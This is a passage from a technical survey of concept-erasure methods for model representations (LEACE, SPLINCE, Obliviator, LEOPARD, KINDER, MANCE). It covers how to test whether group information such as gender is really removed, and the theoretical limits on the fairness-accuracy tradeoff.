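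For the converse, suppose that the means differ, and start from the best constant guess under cross-entropy. It gives everyone the probability p of belonging to group 1, where p is that group's share of the population. The gradient of the average loss with respect to w, at w = 0, is

E[(p − A)Z] = −Cov(Z, A) = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is not zero, so moving w a little towards μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, and a linear classifier beats the constant guess.

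The same calculation shows which matrices achieve linear erasure. Multiplying Z by P changes its covariance with A to P · Cov(Z, A), so the requirement for two groups is Pδ = 0, and deleting one direction is always enough to meet it. With k groups, at most k − 1 directions need to be deleted, which is why LEACE deleted 17 dimensions to remove 18 parts of speech.

### LEACE, the smallest sufficient edit

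Many matrices satisfy Pδ = 0. *Least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE) picks the one that changes the representations least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new:

r(z) = z − W⁺ΠW(z − E[Z])

W is a *whitening* matrix, which rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. Π projects onto the difference in group means after whitening, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula thus finds the part of z that is linearly related to the group, converts it back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. For two groups, and if the covariance matrix Σ of Z is invertible, it simplifies to

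r(z) = z − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − E[Z])] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Mean projection and LEACE both move each point along δ, but by different amounts. Mean projection removes the point's component along δ. LEACE moves the point in proportion to δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − E[Z]), the score a least-squares classifier would use to predict the group. A person's representation therefore moves further under LEACE the more clearly it resembles one group.

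Belrose and colleagues give an example in which LEACE changes the representation less than orthogonal projection does. The first coordinate is +1 or −1 at random, and the second is the sum of the first and the group, which is also coded as +1 or −1. Orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first, which is unrelated to the group, for a mean squared change of 1. If the coordinates already have zero mean, unit variance and no correlation, whitening does nothing and the two methods give the same result. *MidSteer* (2026) uses this fact to show that one common way of deleting a concept from a generative model's activations is a special case of LEACE.

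LEACE can lengthen a representation, which an orthogonal projection never does. When Belrose and colleagues edited every layer of a language model, the representations at some layers grew in length without limit. They solved this by using a weighted average of the LEACE matrix and the orthogonal one. This average sends δ to zero if both matrices do.

A fairness test used the biographies from *Bias in Bios* and a BERT model with frozen weights. The table shows how accurately a classifier predicted each person's profession, and the root-mean-square difference between men's and women's true positive rates across professions.

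| Representation and classifier | Accuracy | True positive rate gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| LEACE, same classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| LEACE, refitted classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier, the last step of the usual procedure, undid about two thirds of the improvement in the gap and raised accuracy by less than a point.

### SPLINCE and the task label

LEACE does not use the outcome Y, so the smallest edit may still delete much of what the task needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constraint. Their method, SPLINCE, looks for the smallest edit that satisfies both

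P · Cov(Z, A) = 0 and P · Cov(Z, Y) = Cov(Z, Y)

The solution is P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW, where W is the whitening matrix as before. The columns of U span all directions orthogonal to the whitened covariance with the group. The columns of V span the whitened covariance with the task label and every direction orthogonal to both covariances. A solution exists only if the two covariances point in different directions. If the task feature in the two-dimensional example lay along (2, 1), no matrix could remove the group difference and keep the feature.

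In that example it lies along the first axis, so SPLINCE must send (2, 1) to zero and leave (1, 0) unchanged. Only one matrix does both, and the table compares it with the matrices from the other two methods, using the same variances as before.

| Method | Edited representation | Squared length kept by the task feature | Mean squared edit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mean projection | (z₁ − 2z₂) × (0.2, −0.4) | 20% | 4.65 |
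| LEACE | (z₁ − 2z₂) × (0.5, −0.25) | 31% | 3.75 |
| SPLINCE | (z₁ − 2z₂) × (1, 0) | 100% | 6.25 |

SPLINCE keeps the whole task feature but makes the largest edit. All three methods leave the same single number, z₁ − 2z₂, and differ only in the direction along which they place it and how much they shrink it. A new classifier trained on the output of any of the three can undo the shrinking with larger weights. Preserving the covariance does not preserve accuracy, because z₂ adds noise that gives this number twice the variance of z₁ within each group.

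Holstege and colleagues prove in general that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without *regularisation* (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions after either one. With regularisation, the choice of projection matters. The example's classifier needs weights more than twice as large after mean projection as after SPLINCE to make the same predictions, and the penalty discourages such large weights. The choice also matters if the final layer is not retrained, because its weights were fitted to the task feature at its original place and size.

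The experiments agree with the theory. In the first, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to tell professors' biographies from others, then removed gender and retrained the final layer with regularisation. They varied how often being a professor coincided with being male in the training data, from 50% to 90%, and tested on data in which the two were unrelated. As the correlation grew, SPLINCE became more accurate than LEACE and SAL, an orthogonal method that is the same as mean projection for two groups, both overall and on the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy. At 90%, LEACE kept 7% of the squared covariance with the task label and SAL kept 0.1%. SPLINCE's advantage disappeared as they weakened the regularisation. Results were similar when they removed the language of a text (English, German or French) from a model that detects toxic comments.

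Gender and profession are less closely related across all 28 professions in the dataset, and in that setting retraining made the methods statistically indistinguishable, even with regularisation. The gap is measured in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, not retrained | Gap, not retrained | Accuracy, retrained | Gap, retrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No edit | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
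| SAL | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
| SPLINCE | 81.1% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 13.3 |

SPLINCE has no clear advantage over LEACE in either setting. All three methods reduce the gap much less here than LEACE did in the earlier test. That test used a BERT model without fine-tuning, and the two papers may average the gap over professions differently.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, ran a separate check on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and they removed information about whether the patient had a chest tube. With retrained linear classifiers, SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009.

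The case for SPLINCE is stronger in language models, whose final layer usually takes too much compute to retrain. Holstege and colleagues gave three Llama models openings such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). The first aim was to remove the influence of stereotypes, and the second was to keep that of facts. All three methods achieved the first aim. One extra point of stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 to 4.0 before editing and by 0.8 to 0.9 afterwards, where 1 means no influence. The table shows the same multiplier for the factual score.

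| Model | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE kept the most factual influence in every model, but the multiplier for that influence rose by more than half in two models and fell by almost a third in the other. On Winobias, a test of which profession a pronoun refers to, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than its rivals in two of the three models. Its performance on that test got worse as the researchers edited more layers. They suspect the constraint is the cause, because with 40 professions it fixes up to 40 directions at every layer, however large an edit that requires.

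### Group differences among people with the same outcome

If an outcome is more common in one group, giving the groups equal means overall usually makes their means unequal among people with the same outcome. Among the 200 job applicants from earlier, 50% of the men and 20% of the women are qualified. Suppose a linear score computed from the edited representation is d points higher on average for qualified applicants of either sex than for unqualified ones. If unqualified men average m points and unqualified women average f, the overall averages are m + 0.5d for men and f + 0.2d for women. Linear erasure makes these equal, so f = m + 0.3d. Women therefore score 0.3d points above men with the same qualifications on average, and anyone who knows who is qualified can use that difference to predict sex.

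He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever outcome and group are associated. No edit can then equalise the group means both overall and within each outcome without destroying the linear information about the outcome. SPLINCE is designed to preserve that information, so it cannot equalise both. The conflict may also explain why refitted classifiers restored much of the true positive rate gap in the biographies, since that gap compares men and women in the same profession.

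Linear methods also have class-conditional versions. For biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each INLP classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. He and colleagues adapted LEACE to delete the mean difference between groups within each outcome, which removes at most two directions when there are two outcomes. They compared it with ordinary LEACE on the X-rays, where 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, against 11% of the others. Ordinary LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, while the class-conditional version lowered it only to 0.865. When the researchers fitted and tested the edits on the same X-rays, a logistic regression given the diagnosis could still detect chest tubes within each diagnosis after ordinary LEACE, with AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530. After the class-conditional version, the regression's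 AUROCs were 0.502 and 0.483, no better than chance.

A developer who knows everyone's group can make a smaller edit than LEACE by subtracting from each representation the difference between its group's mean and the overall mean. In the two-dimensional example, this reduces the mean squared edit from 3.75 to 1.25. On the X-rays, however, an edit of this kind made it easier for a neural network to detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The network's AUROC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with unedited representations.

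### Equal means with different spreads

Suppose a representation is a single number, z. Half of group 0 has z = −1 and half has z = +1, while half of group 1 has z = −3 and half has z = +3. Both group means are zero, so the representation already satisfies linear erasure, and LEACE would leave it unchanged. A logistic regression fitted to predict group from z gives everyone the same probability. But |z| is 1 for everyone in group 0 and 3 for everyone in group 1, so a classifier that uses |z| can identify the group without error.

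Even a linear rule can partly recover group membership. If the groups are equally large, guessing "group 1" whenever z is above 2 is right for all of group 0 and half of group 1, or 75% of people. The theorem still holds because it concerns convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. A standard linear probe minimises a convex loss, so it would miss this rule.

Real representations contain a great deal of group information that linear projection does not remove. After INLP had reduced a linear classifier to 49.3% accuracy on the word vectors, a small neural network still identified the words' gender associations 85.0% of the time. A study by He and colleagues applied LEACE to photographs of faces, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. For each pair, the task was to predict one attribute after using LEACE to remove the other.

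| Classifier trained to recover the removed attribute | Average AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---:|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.50 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.54–0.55 |
| Neural network, tested on new people | 0.86–0.90 |

The first row holds by construction, so a developer who runs only that test learns nothing about leakage. The second row shows a small excess because LEACE equalises the group means in a sample, and the population means differ slightly from the sample means. This error grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with sample size.

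The problem in the third row is more serious, and Akbari and colleagues report that INLP, R-LACE and LEACE all share it. Some nonlinear methods now use linear erasure only as a first step. For example, *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) runs LEACE to remove the difference in means, then tries to remove the information that remains.

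## Nonlinear removal and testing whether group information is gone

Linear erasure gives every group the same average representation. Hiding group membership from every classifier takes more. The edited representation, Z′, must have the same distribution in every group, which is marginal invariance. For two groups coded 0 and 1, this means that no function of Z′ may correlate with the group:

Cov(f(Z′), A) = 0 for every function f

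Linear erasure guarantees this only when f is linear. Several recent methods aim to extend the guarantee to nonlinear f, but their guarantees depend on assumptions that real data may not meet, so developers still have to test what group information remains.

### Linear erasure on nonlinear features

One way to extend linear erasure is to compute nonlinear features φ(z) and then equalise their group means. KCE and kSAL do this with the features that a kernel defines.

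In the earlier example, a single number z is ±1 in group 0 and ±3 in group 1. The features φ(z) = (z, z²) have group means (0, 1) and (0, 9), which differ only in the second feature. Mean projection and LEACE both replace that feature with a constant and leave z unchanged, so a classifier can still square z and identify everyone's group.

Adding more features does not solve the problem in general. If the groups have the same mean on the edited features, no linear function of those features can predict the group, but a classifier can apply a second nonlinear function to them and may still recover it. According to Akbari and colleagues, this kind of erasure would guarantee independence from the group only if the features were roughly Gaussian.

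The alternative is to measure the dependence between the edited representation Z′ and the group A. With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero only if Z′ and A are independent, in which case no function of Z′ can reveal the group. There is no formula for the edit that achieves this and preserves the most other information, so developers have to search for that edit by training.

### How Obliviator works

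Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, edits the representations in rounds. Write Z for the original representation and Zᵢ for the one that enters round i. A round goes as follows:

1. Train a small neural network, the encoder, to compute Z′ from Zᵢ.
2. Solve an eigenvalue problem to choose new coordinates for Z′.
3. Pass the result, Zᵢ₊₁, to a new encoder and repeat until probes for the group fall to chance.

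The encoder minimises a loss with four terms:

HSIC(Z′, A) − τ_z HSIC(Z′, Z) − τ_i HSIC(Z′, Zᵢ) − τ_y HSIC(Z′, Y)

The first term penalises dependence on the group. The others reward dependence on the original representation, the current representation and the task label Y. Developers without task labels drop the last term. The two representation terms are useful even with labels, because HSIC adds up many patterns of dependence. Training can lose a weak pattern if that lowers the group term, and a pattern that is weak relative to Y may be much stronger relative to Z.

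The eigenvalue step makes the surviving task information easier for the next encoder to find. It looks for functions of Z′ that covary strongly with Z, Zᵢ and Y but have zero covariance with the group:

Qᵀ(CᵢᵀCᵢ + τ_z C_zᵀC_z + τ_y C_yᵀC_y)Qv = λv

Each C is a covariance matrix between nonlinear features of Z′ and nonlinear features of Zᵢ, Z or Y. The columns of Q span the directions that have no covariance with the group. Each eigenvector v defines one function, and Obliviator keeps the functions whose eigenvalue λ exceeds a small fraction of the largest eigenvalue. On its own, this step would be linear erasure on nonlinear features, with the weakness described above. The next encoder has to remove the group information that this step misses.

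Repetition was necessary. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder, with either one or four hidden layers, accuracy at predicting gender fell at first and then levelled off above chance. On representations from a fine-tuned BERT model, Obliviator took about five minutes to reduce the best probe's accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 63%, and another 93 minutes to reduce it to chance.

The edit can also change the size of the representation. At one stage in the same experiment, only three numbers remained, and a classifier could still use them to identify the right profession out of 28 about 85% of the time. Avitan and colleagues point out that a developer cannot put a resized representation back into the middle of the original model, which requires a vector of the original length.

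### What Obliviator achieved

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on the biographies from *Bias in Bios* and on two sets of tweets. For the tweets, the task was to predict the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, and the group was the author's race, inferred from dialect. After Obliviator was applied, the best of ten probes predicted group membership at close to chance on all three datasets. After the best rival method, the best probe was still 12 to 14 points above chance on fine-tuned representations and 8 to 12 points above on representations from a model without fine-tuning.

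The loss in task accuracy depended on the language model. GPT-2 gave much the same results as BERT. With Llama 3.2 1B, classifiers predicted professions more accurately at the same level of gender accuracy. With DeepSeek 7B, they lost only a little profession accuracy by the time gender accuracy fell to chance, provided that Obliviator had used profession labels. Akbari and colleagues conclude that more capable models separate gender from profession better, so the loss partly reflects what a model has learned. Four models are limited evidence for that conclusion, and their representations also differ in size, from 768 numbers in BERT and GPT-2 to 2,048 in Llama and 4,096 in DeepSeek.

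Removing group information can lower accuracy more when group and outcome are correlated in the data. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English and gave the sad tweets the opposite proportions. They then ran Obliviator without sentiment labels until probes identified race 55% of the time. Accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.4% to 74.5% when the share was 50%, and from 72.4% to 57.8% when it was 80%. The researchers attribute the larger loss to a biased estimate of dependence from skewed samples, but some loss is unavoidable because sentiment itself predicts race in the skewed data.

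### Other nonlinear methods and their assumptions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keep the edit linear but train it with a nonlinear measure of dependence. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection P = UUᵀ that keeps r dimensions, a number the developer chooses. It minimises

L = MMD²(PZ | A = 0, PZ | A = 1) + γ‖UᵀU − I‖²

The first term compares the two groups after projection, using a sum of five Gaussian kernels of different widths. The second term keeps UUᵀ close to a true projection. A "cascaded" version runs LEACE first, because LEOPARD alone is poor at removing strong linear signals.

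If the MMD term reaches zero in the whole population, no classifier can recover the group. But LEOPARD assumes that all group information lies in a limited set of directions, which it can delete without losing everything else. In the one-number example, the only projection that removes the group information also deletes the number. On one collection of tweets, the cascaded version kept only 15 dimensions, and a probe still identified race 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

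*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) projects in a space of nonlinear features instead. It converts z into M *random Fourier features*, √(2/M) · cos(ωⱼᵀz + bⱼ), where ωⱼ and bⱼ are random. The inner products of these features approximate a Gaussian kernel. KINDER keeps a running average of the features for each group, called the group's prototype, and removes the directions in which the prototypes differ. The rest of the model uses the projected features.

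The basic form of KINDER is another case of linear erasure on nonlinear features. Higher-order versions also delete directions in which the groups' covariances or third moments differ. The main theorem guarantees equality across groups only for the statistics the developer chose, and it assumes exact population averages. Proving full independence also requires assuming that those statistics determine the whole distribution of the projected features. Another theorem proves full independence for a projection of the ordinary representation, but it assumes that every group's distribution is a linearly transformed and shifted version of one shared distribution.

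On tweets, some dependence remained after projection. HSIC fell to 97.5% of its original value with the basic version, 68.7% with the second-order version and 43.3% with the third-order one. An exact projection would close the gap between the group means, but the basic version left 99.8% of it, so errors in estimating the prototypes probably matter as well. KINDER did better on prediction. Across three runs on the biographies, it raised accuracy from 80.1% to 82.1% and reduced the root-mean-square gap in true positive rates between men and women from 19.6 to 14.3 points. LEACE reduced that gap further, to 13.0 points, but slightly lowered accuracy.

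The conditional autoencoder of Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, concentrates on preserving everything except the group. An encoder computes Z′ from Z, and a decoder d tries to reconstruct Z from Z′ and the group label:

L = E‖Z − d(Z′, A)‖² + λ · HSIC(Z′, A)

Because the decoder receives the group label separately, Z′ does not need to contain it. If Z′ is independent of A, the information it keeps about the original representation is

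I(Z; Z′) = H(Z | A) − H(Z | Z′, A)

The edit cannot change the first term on the right. The second term is the uncertainty about Z that remains given Z′ and the group, and it is zero if the decoder reconstructs Z perfectly. So if reconstruction is perfect and Z′ is exactly independent of the group, Z′ keeps as much information as any representation independent of the group can.

This guarantee assumes independence and does not show that training will achieve it. It also assumes that the representation combines the group with other information that is statistically independent of the group. Biographies violate the second assumption because profession, which is part of the other information, correlates with gender. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues found that small violations made the results only slightly worse.

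The table compares three of the methods on biographies, using representations from a BERT model without fine-tuning. Always guessing the larger gender group would be correct about 54% of the time.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No edit | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, cascaded, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
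| LEOPARD, cascaded, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

The autoencoder's advantage over Obliviator is large, especially since the autoencoder used no profession labels. Comparisons between the two papers are less reliable because their probes may differ in strength.

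Avitan and colleagues' method, MANCE, is designed to limit damage to other information by controlling where each representation can move. It trains a neural probe to predict the group and calculates which change in each representation would most affect the prediction. It then finds the representation's nearest neighbours among the unedited representations and keeps only the part of the change that lies along the directions in which those neighbours vary. No step may exceed a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbours. MANCE repeats this edit many times and trains a new probe every eight rounds, because removing the easiest signal can expose others.

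The method relies on the hypothesis that natural representations lie near a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that edits along this surface do less harm. Avitan and colleagues support the hypothesis with experiments but do not prove that the method removes all the group information.

### How to test a removal claim

For a sound test, the tester waits until removal is complete, freezes the model and the edit, and then trains new probes. An adversary or probe from training may fail to predict group membership only because it did not keep up with changes in the representations.

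The probes should come from several families of classifier. Akbari and colleagues trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines (classifiers that can draw curved boundaries by comparing examples with a kernel) and reported the highest accuracy of the ten. In one of their experiments, the neural probes predicted gender no better than chance from an edited representation, while a support vector machine reached about 80% accuracy. The neural probes reached a similar accuracy after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so the edited representation had still contained gender information that the neural probes had failed to learn.

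Testers need separate data for training the probes and for measuring their accuracy, and neither set should include people whose data the developer used to fit the edit. An edit can look perfect on the data it was fitted to, as LEACE does by construction. Reporting the best of ten probes on the test data may slightly overstate the remaining information, which is a safe error when checking a removal claim. But choosing the version of the edit that leaves probe accuracy closest to chance on the test data makes removal look more complete than it is.

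A flexible classifier trained to predict group membership can usually memorise its training examples, so if it cannot, the groups probably overlap closely. As Obliviator proceeded, the accuracy of a neural network with five hidden layers fell close to chance even on its own training data. Akbari and colleagues regard this as stronger evidence than two-dimensional plots of the representations, which can distort distances.

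The baseline for accuracy is the share of the largest group. In the tweets labelled for sentiment, 63% are in Standard American English, so a probe with 63% accuracy does no better than always guessing that dialect. But a probe can match the baseline even when group information remains. Suppose that 10 of 100 people belong to a minority, and that all 10 are among the 50 people with a certain feature. Only 10 of those 50 are in the minority, so the best guess for everyone is "majority", and no probe using only this feature can beat 90% accuracy. Its AUROC would be 0.78, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. A test should therefore report AUROC or cross-entropy as well as accuracy.

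A test of removal should also report confidence intervals for the probe's accuracy. With two groups of equal size and 2,400 people in the test set, the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a 95% interval of about two percentage points on either side of 50%. Narrowing that to half a point on either side takes about 38,000 people. A small test that finds no significant difference from chance is therefore weak evidence of removal. Repeating the whole procedure with different random seeds shows how much the result depends on randomness in training, which the interval for a single trained probe doesn't include.

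### Why a failed probe is only a lower bound

A probe's loss, like an adversary's, gives only a lower bound on the group information in the representation. A better probe can raise this bound, so no number of failed probes gives an upper bound.

Group information can survive an edit even when probes fail to find it. As an extreme example, suppose an edit rounds every number in the representation to nine decimal places and then adds a tenth digit, which is 0 for men and 1 for women. Ordinary probes would almost certainly miss it, but anyone who knew to check the tenth digit could identify every person's sex. A neural network that edits representations could similarly scatter the groups into a fine pattern without making their distributions equal. Akbari and colleagues note that this kind of shuffling can be reversible. HSIC protects against it only partly, because estimates from finite data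 detect dependence well only if it is fairly smooth.

Simai and colleagues supplement their probes with a permutation test. Such a test shuffles the group labels many times and checks whether HSIC is higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. Its result does not depend on how well a classifier trains, but it can miss dependence that the kernel cannot detect or that the sample is too small to reveal.

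Another approach is to measure how hard group membership is to learn from the representations. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to send the group labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to learn the pattern. It can rank removal methods differently than probe accuracy does. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that a probe identified gender in 58.8% of biographies after FaRM, an earlier nonlinear method, and in 54.1% after LEOPARD with 50 dimensions. But description length was also higher after FaRM, at 237 kilobits against 194, so by that measure gender was harder to learn, even though the probe was eventually more accurate.

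Whether hidden group information matters depends on who will use the representation. If Z′ is independent of the group, so is anything computed from Z′ alone, including the output of a new task head. If the edit only hid the information, a new head may learn to use it. Fine-tuning the encoder further is riskier, because the encoder receives the original input and can compute group information again. Developers who refit the edit after such an update therefore also need to repeat the test.

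### How often removal fails

Most methods leave detectable information in most settings. Avitan and colleagues compared them on 13 language models and three attributes (gender in biographies, sycophancy and the safety of a response). In each of these 39 settings, they trained a new neural probe and measured accuracy on a related task, such as predicting profession. The table counts the settings in which the probe's accuracy was within half a point of the majority baseline and accuracy on the related task fell by no more than five points. MANCE++ is a version of MANCE that first removes differences in the group means and the largest differences in covariance.

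| Method | Settings at chance, out of 39 | Average accuracy above baseline (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| IGBP (an earlier nonlinear method) | 4 | 9.4 |
| LEACE | 5 | 18.6 |
| INLP | 8 | 13.7 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 11 | 10.0 |
| Obliviator | 13 | 4.0 |
| MANCE | 24 | 1.8 |
| MANCE++ | 34 | 0.0 |

The averages leave out settings in which a method exceeded the five-point limit. MANCE++ without the constraint exceeded it in seven settings, so its average overstates its performance. However, that version also replaced the individual step-size limits with a single step size for everyone, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of following the manifold.

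Gender was especially hard to remove without hurting predictions of profession. Within the five-point limit, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance for 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so for none. This is consistent with the results of Akbari and colleagues, who ran Obliviator until gender prediction reached chance and accepted whatever accuracy was lost. Avitan and colleagues also fitted each method on only 7,200 examples per setting, which may be too few for Obliviator to estimate dependence well.

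The success counts are probably too high. Avitan and colleagues used one family of probe, a two-layer neural network, and MANCE itself removes the signals that a neural probe finds. Each test set had 2,400 examples, so the half-point threshold is smaller than the sampling error. For methods that edit in steps, they also picked the step whose test result was closest to chance.

A removal method can look much less effective when tested with stronger probes. Saillenfest and Lemberger reported that after KRaM, another earlier nonlinear method, neural probes identified gender in 56.4% of biographies, about three points above chance. Using ten probes, Akbari and colleagues found accuracy at least eight points above chance after KRaM and every other earlier method they tested on such representations. Differences in how the two teams trained KRaM may explain part of the discrepancy.

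## What removal costs in predictive accuracy

Even a perfect removal method can lower accuracy when outcome and group are correlated. Part of the loss depends only on the groups' outcome rates. The rest depends on the input data, what the representation encodes and how well training goes.

### A floor under the two error rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that a model satisfying demographic parity must make errors if the groups' outcome rates differ. Let π_a be the share of group a with a positive outcome, r_a the share that receives a positive prediction, and e_a the group's error rate. The proof has three steps:

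1. In each group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the share of positive outcomes only through errors, so |π_a − r_a| ≤ e_a.
2. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same share of positive predictions, r.
3. The distance from π₀ to π₁ is at most the distance from π₀ to r plus the distance from r to π₁. Therefore

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − r| + |r − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

Suppose that 30 of 100 people in group 0 and 50 of 100 in group 1 would repay a loan. If a lender approves the same number of people in each group, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 20%, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. The table shows the fewest errors the lender can make in that case.

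| Approved in each group | Errors in group 0 | Errors in group 1 | Sum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Any approval rate from 30% to 50% can reach the lower bound on error, but the rate changes how the errors are split between the groups. At 30%, the lender turns away 20 people in group 1 who would have repaid, while at 50% it lends to 20 people in group 0 who will default. Both kinds of error count equally toward the bound.

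The floor is zero if the outcome rates are equal. It is also lower if the model satisfies parity only approximately:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − |r₀ − r₁|

A lender that approves 30% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 could therefore be right about everyone. Zhao and Gordon prove a similar result for representations, with |r₀ − r₁| replaced by the *total variation distance* between the groups' distributions of Z. For groups of equal size, this distance is twice the accuracy of the best possible probe, minus 1. If that probe is 55% accurate, the distance is 0.1 and the floor in the loan example drops from 20% to 10%. A weak probe would underestimate the distance and therefore overestimate the floor.

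Overall accuracy can stay high even when the lower bound on error is high, because the bound does not depend on group size. If group 1 makes up 90% of applicants, a lender that approves half of each group can have an overall error rate of 2%, with all the errors in the smaller group, where the error rate is 20%.

The bound also sets a minimum for total error, which includes errors the model would make without removal. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network to predict which adults in 1994 US census data earned at least $50,000, as 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. Under parity, the error rates for men and women must therefore sum to at least 19.7%. But they already summed to 27.5% with no penalty, so the bound cannot show that parity would have made this model less accurate.

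Finally, the bound assumes the recorded outcomes are correct. If the records are biased, so is the measured loss of accuracy. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) illustrates this with a simulation with known true outcomes. A fair decision method scored worse than an unfair one on the recorded outcomes, but about the same on the true ones.

### When the input does not allow the floor

Whether a model can reach the floor depends on its input. Suppose that in the loan example the input shows only whether each person would repay. The model can then approve repayers and defaulters at different rates, but it can't treat repayers in group 0 differently from repayers in group 1. Since the groups contain different shares of repayers, the two groups' approval rates are equal only if repayers and defaulters have the same chance of approval. The best such rule rejects everyone, and its error rates of 30% and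 50% sum to 80%, four times the floor. To do better, the model needs input that reveals the group, so that it can treat equally creditworthy people in the two groups differently.

Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, accordingly distinguish two limits. The *label-space* limit depends only on the joint distribution of outcomes and groups. The *data-space* limit is the best any model can achieve from the available input. A model could do better than the data-space limit only with additional data, and no model can do better than the label-space limit. In the loan example, the smallest sum of error rates under parity is 20% in the label space and 80% in the data space.

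For squared error, Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, give a formula for the smallest loss. Let f*(z) be the best prediction of the outcome from the representation, and let Δ be the difference between its averages in the two groups. Let q(z) be the *propensity*, here the probability that a person with representation z belongs to group 1. A change to the predictions closes the gap only if it cancels the covariance between f* and q. The smallest such change is proportional to q(z) minus its average, and it raises the mean squared error by

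Cov(f*, q)² / Var(q) = p(1 − p)Δ² / R²

Here p is group 1's share of the population, and R² is the share of the variance in group membership that the representation explains. Closing half the gap loses a quarter as much predictive accuracy as closing all of it.

In the loan example with equal groups and an input that shows only repayment, p(1 − p) is 0.25, Δ is 0.2 and R² is about 0.042. Removing group membership adds 0.24 to the error, which is the entire variance of the outcome, so the representation no longer predicts repayment. Yet the best probe would identify the group only 60% of the time. The loss in accuracy depends on how closely the group signal coincides with the signal that predicts the outcome, so it can be large even when the group is hard to decode.

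The formula gives only the accuracy lost by removing the average gap. Marginal invariance also requires equal averages, so imposing it lowers accuracy by at least as much. These losses are relative to the best possible predictor, and an imperfect model may lose less because its predictions may already contain less of the gap.

Hounzinhin and colleagues studied models that predict whether students will answer their next exercise correctly. Removing the gap between groups raised the Brier score, the mean squared error of a predicted probability, by only 0.021 on average, but the added errors were systematic. The models overestimated the chance of success for the group that was behind and underestimated it for the other group. A tutoring program that offers help when predicted success is low would then offer less help to the students who are behind.

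### How much other information can remain

Developers who remove group information before they know the task want to keep as much other information as possible. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the upper limit on what they can keep as H(Z | A), the uncertainty about the representation that remains once the group is known. The formula for the conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues implies the same limit, because it subtracts a nonnegative term from H(Z | A).

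A representation can keep much of its information after group membership is removed. Suppose a representation takes four equally common values, one each for qualified men, unqualified men, qualified women and unqualified women. It contains two bits of information, one of which is the person's sex. An edit that merges the two qualified values and the two unqualified values removes sex completely and keeps the other bit, which is the most that any edit can keep while removing sex completely.

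The paper assumes that there are finitely many possible representations, that they outnumber the groups, and that each occurs in only one group. Under the last assumption, a perfect probe could always identify the group. That assumption fails in the loan example when the input shows only repayment, because both groups contain repayers and defaulters. In that case the ceiling is 0.94 bits, but complete removal leaves no information.

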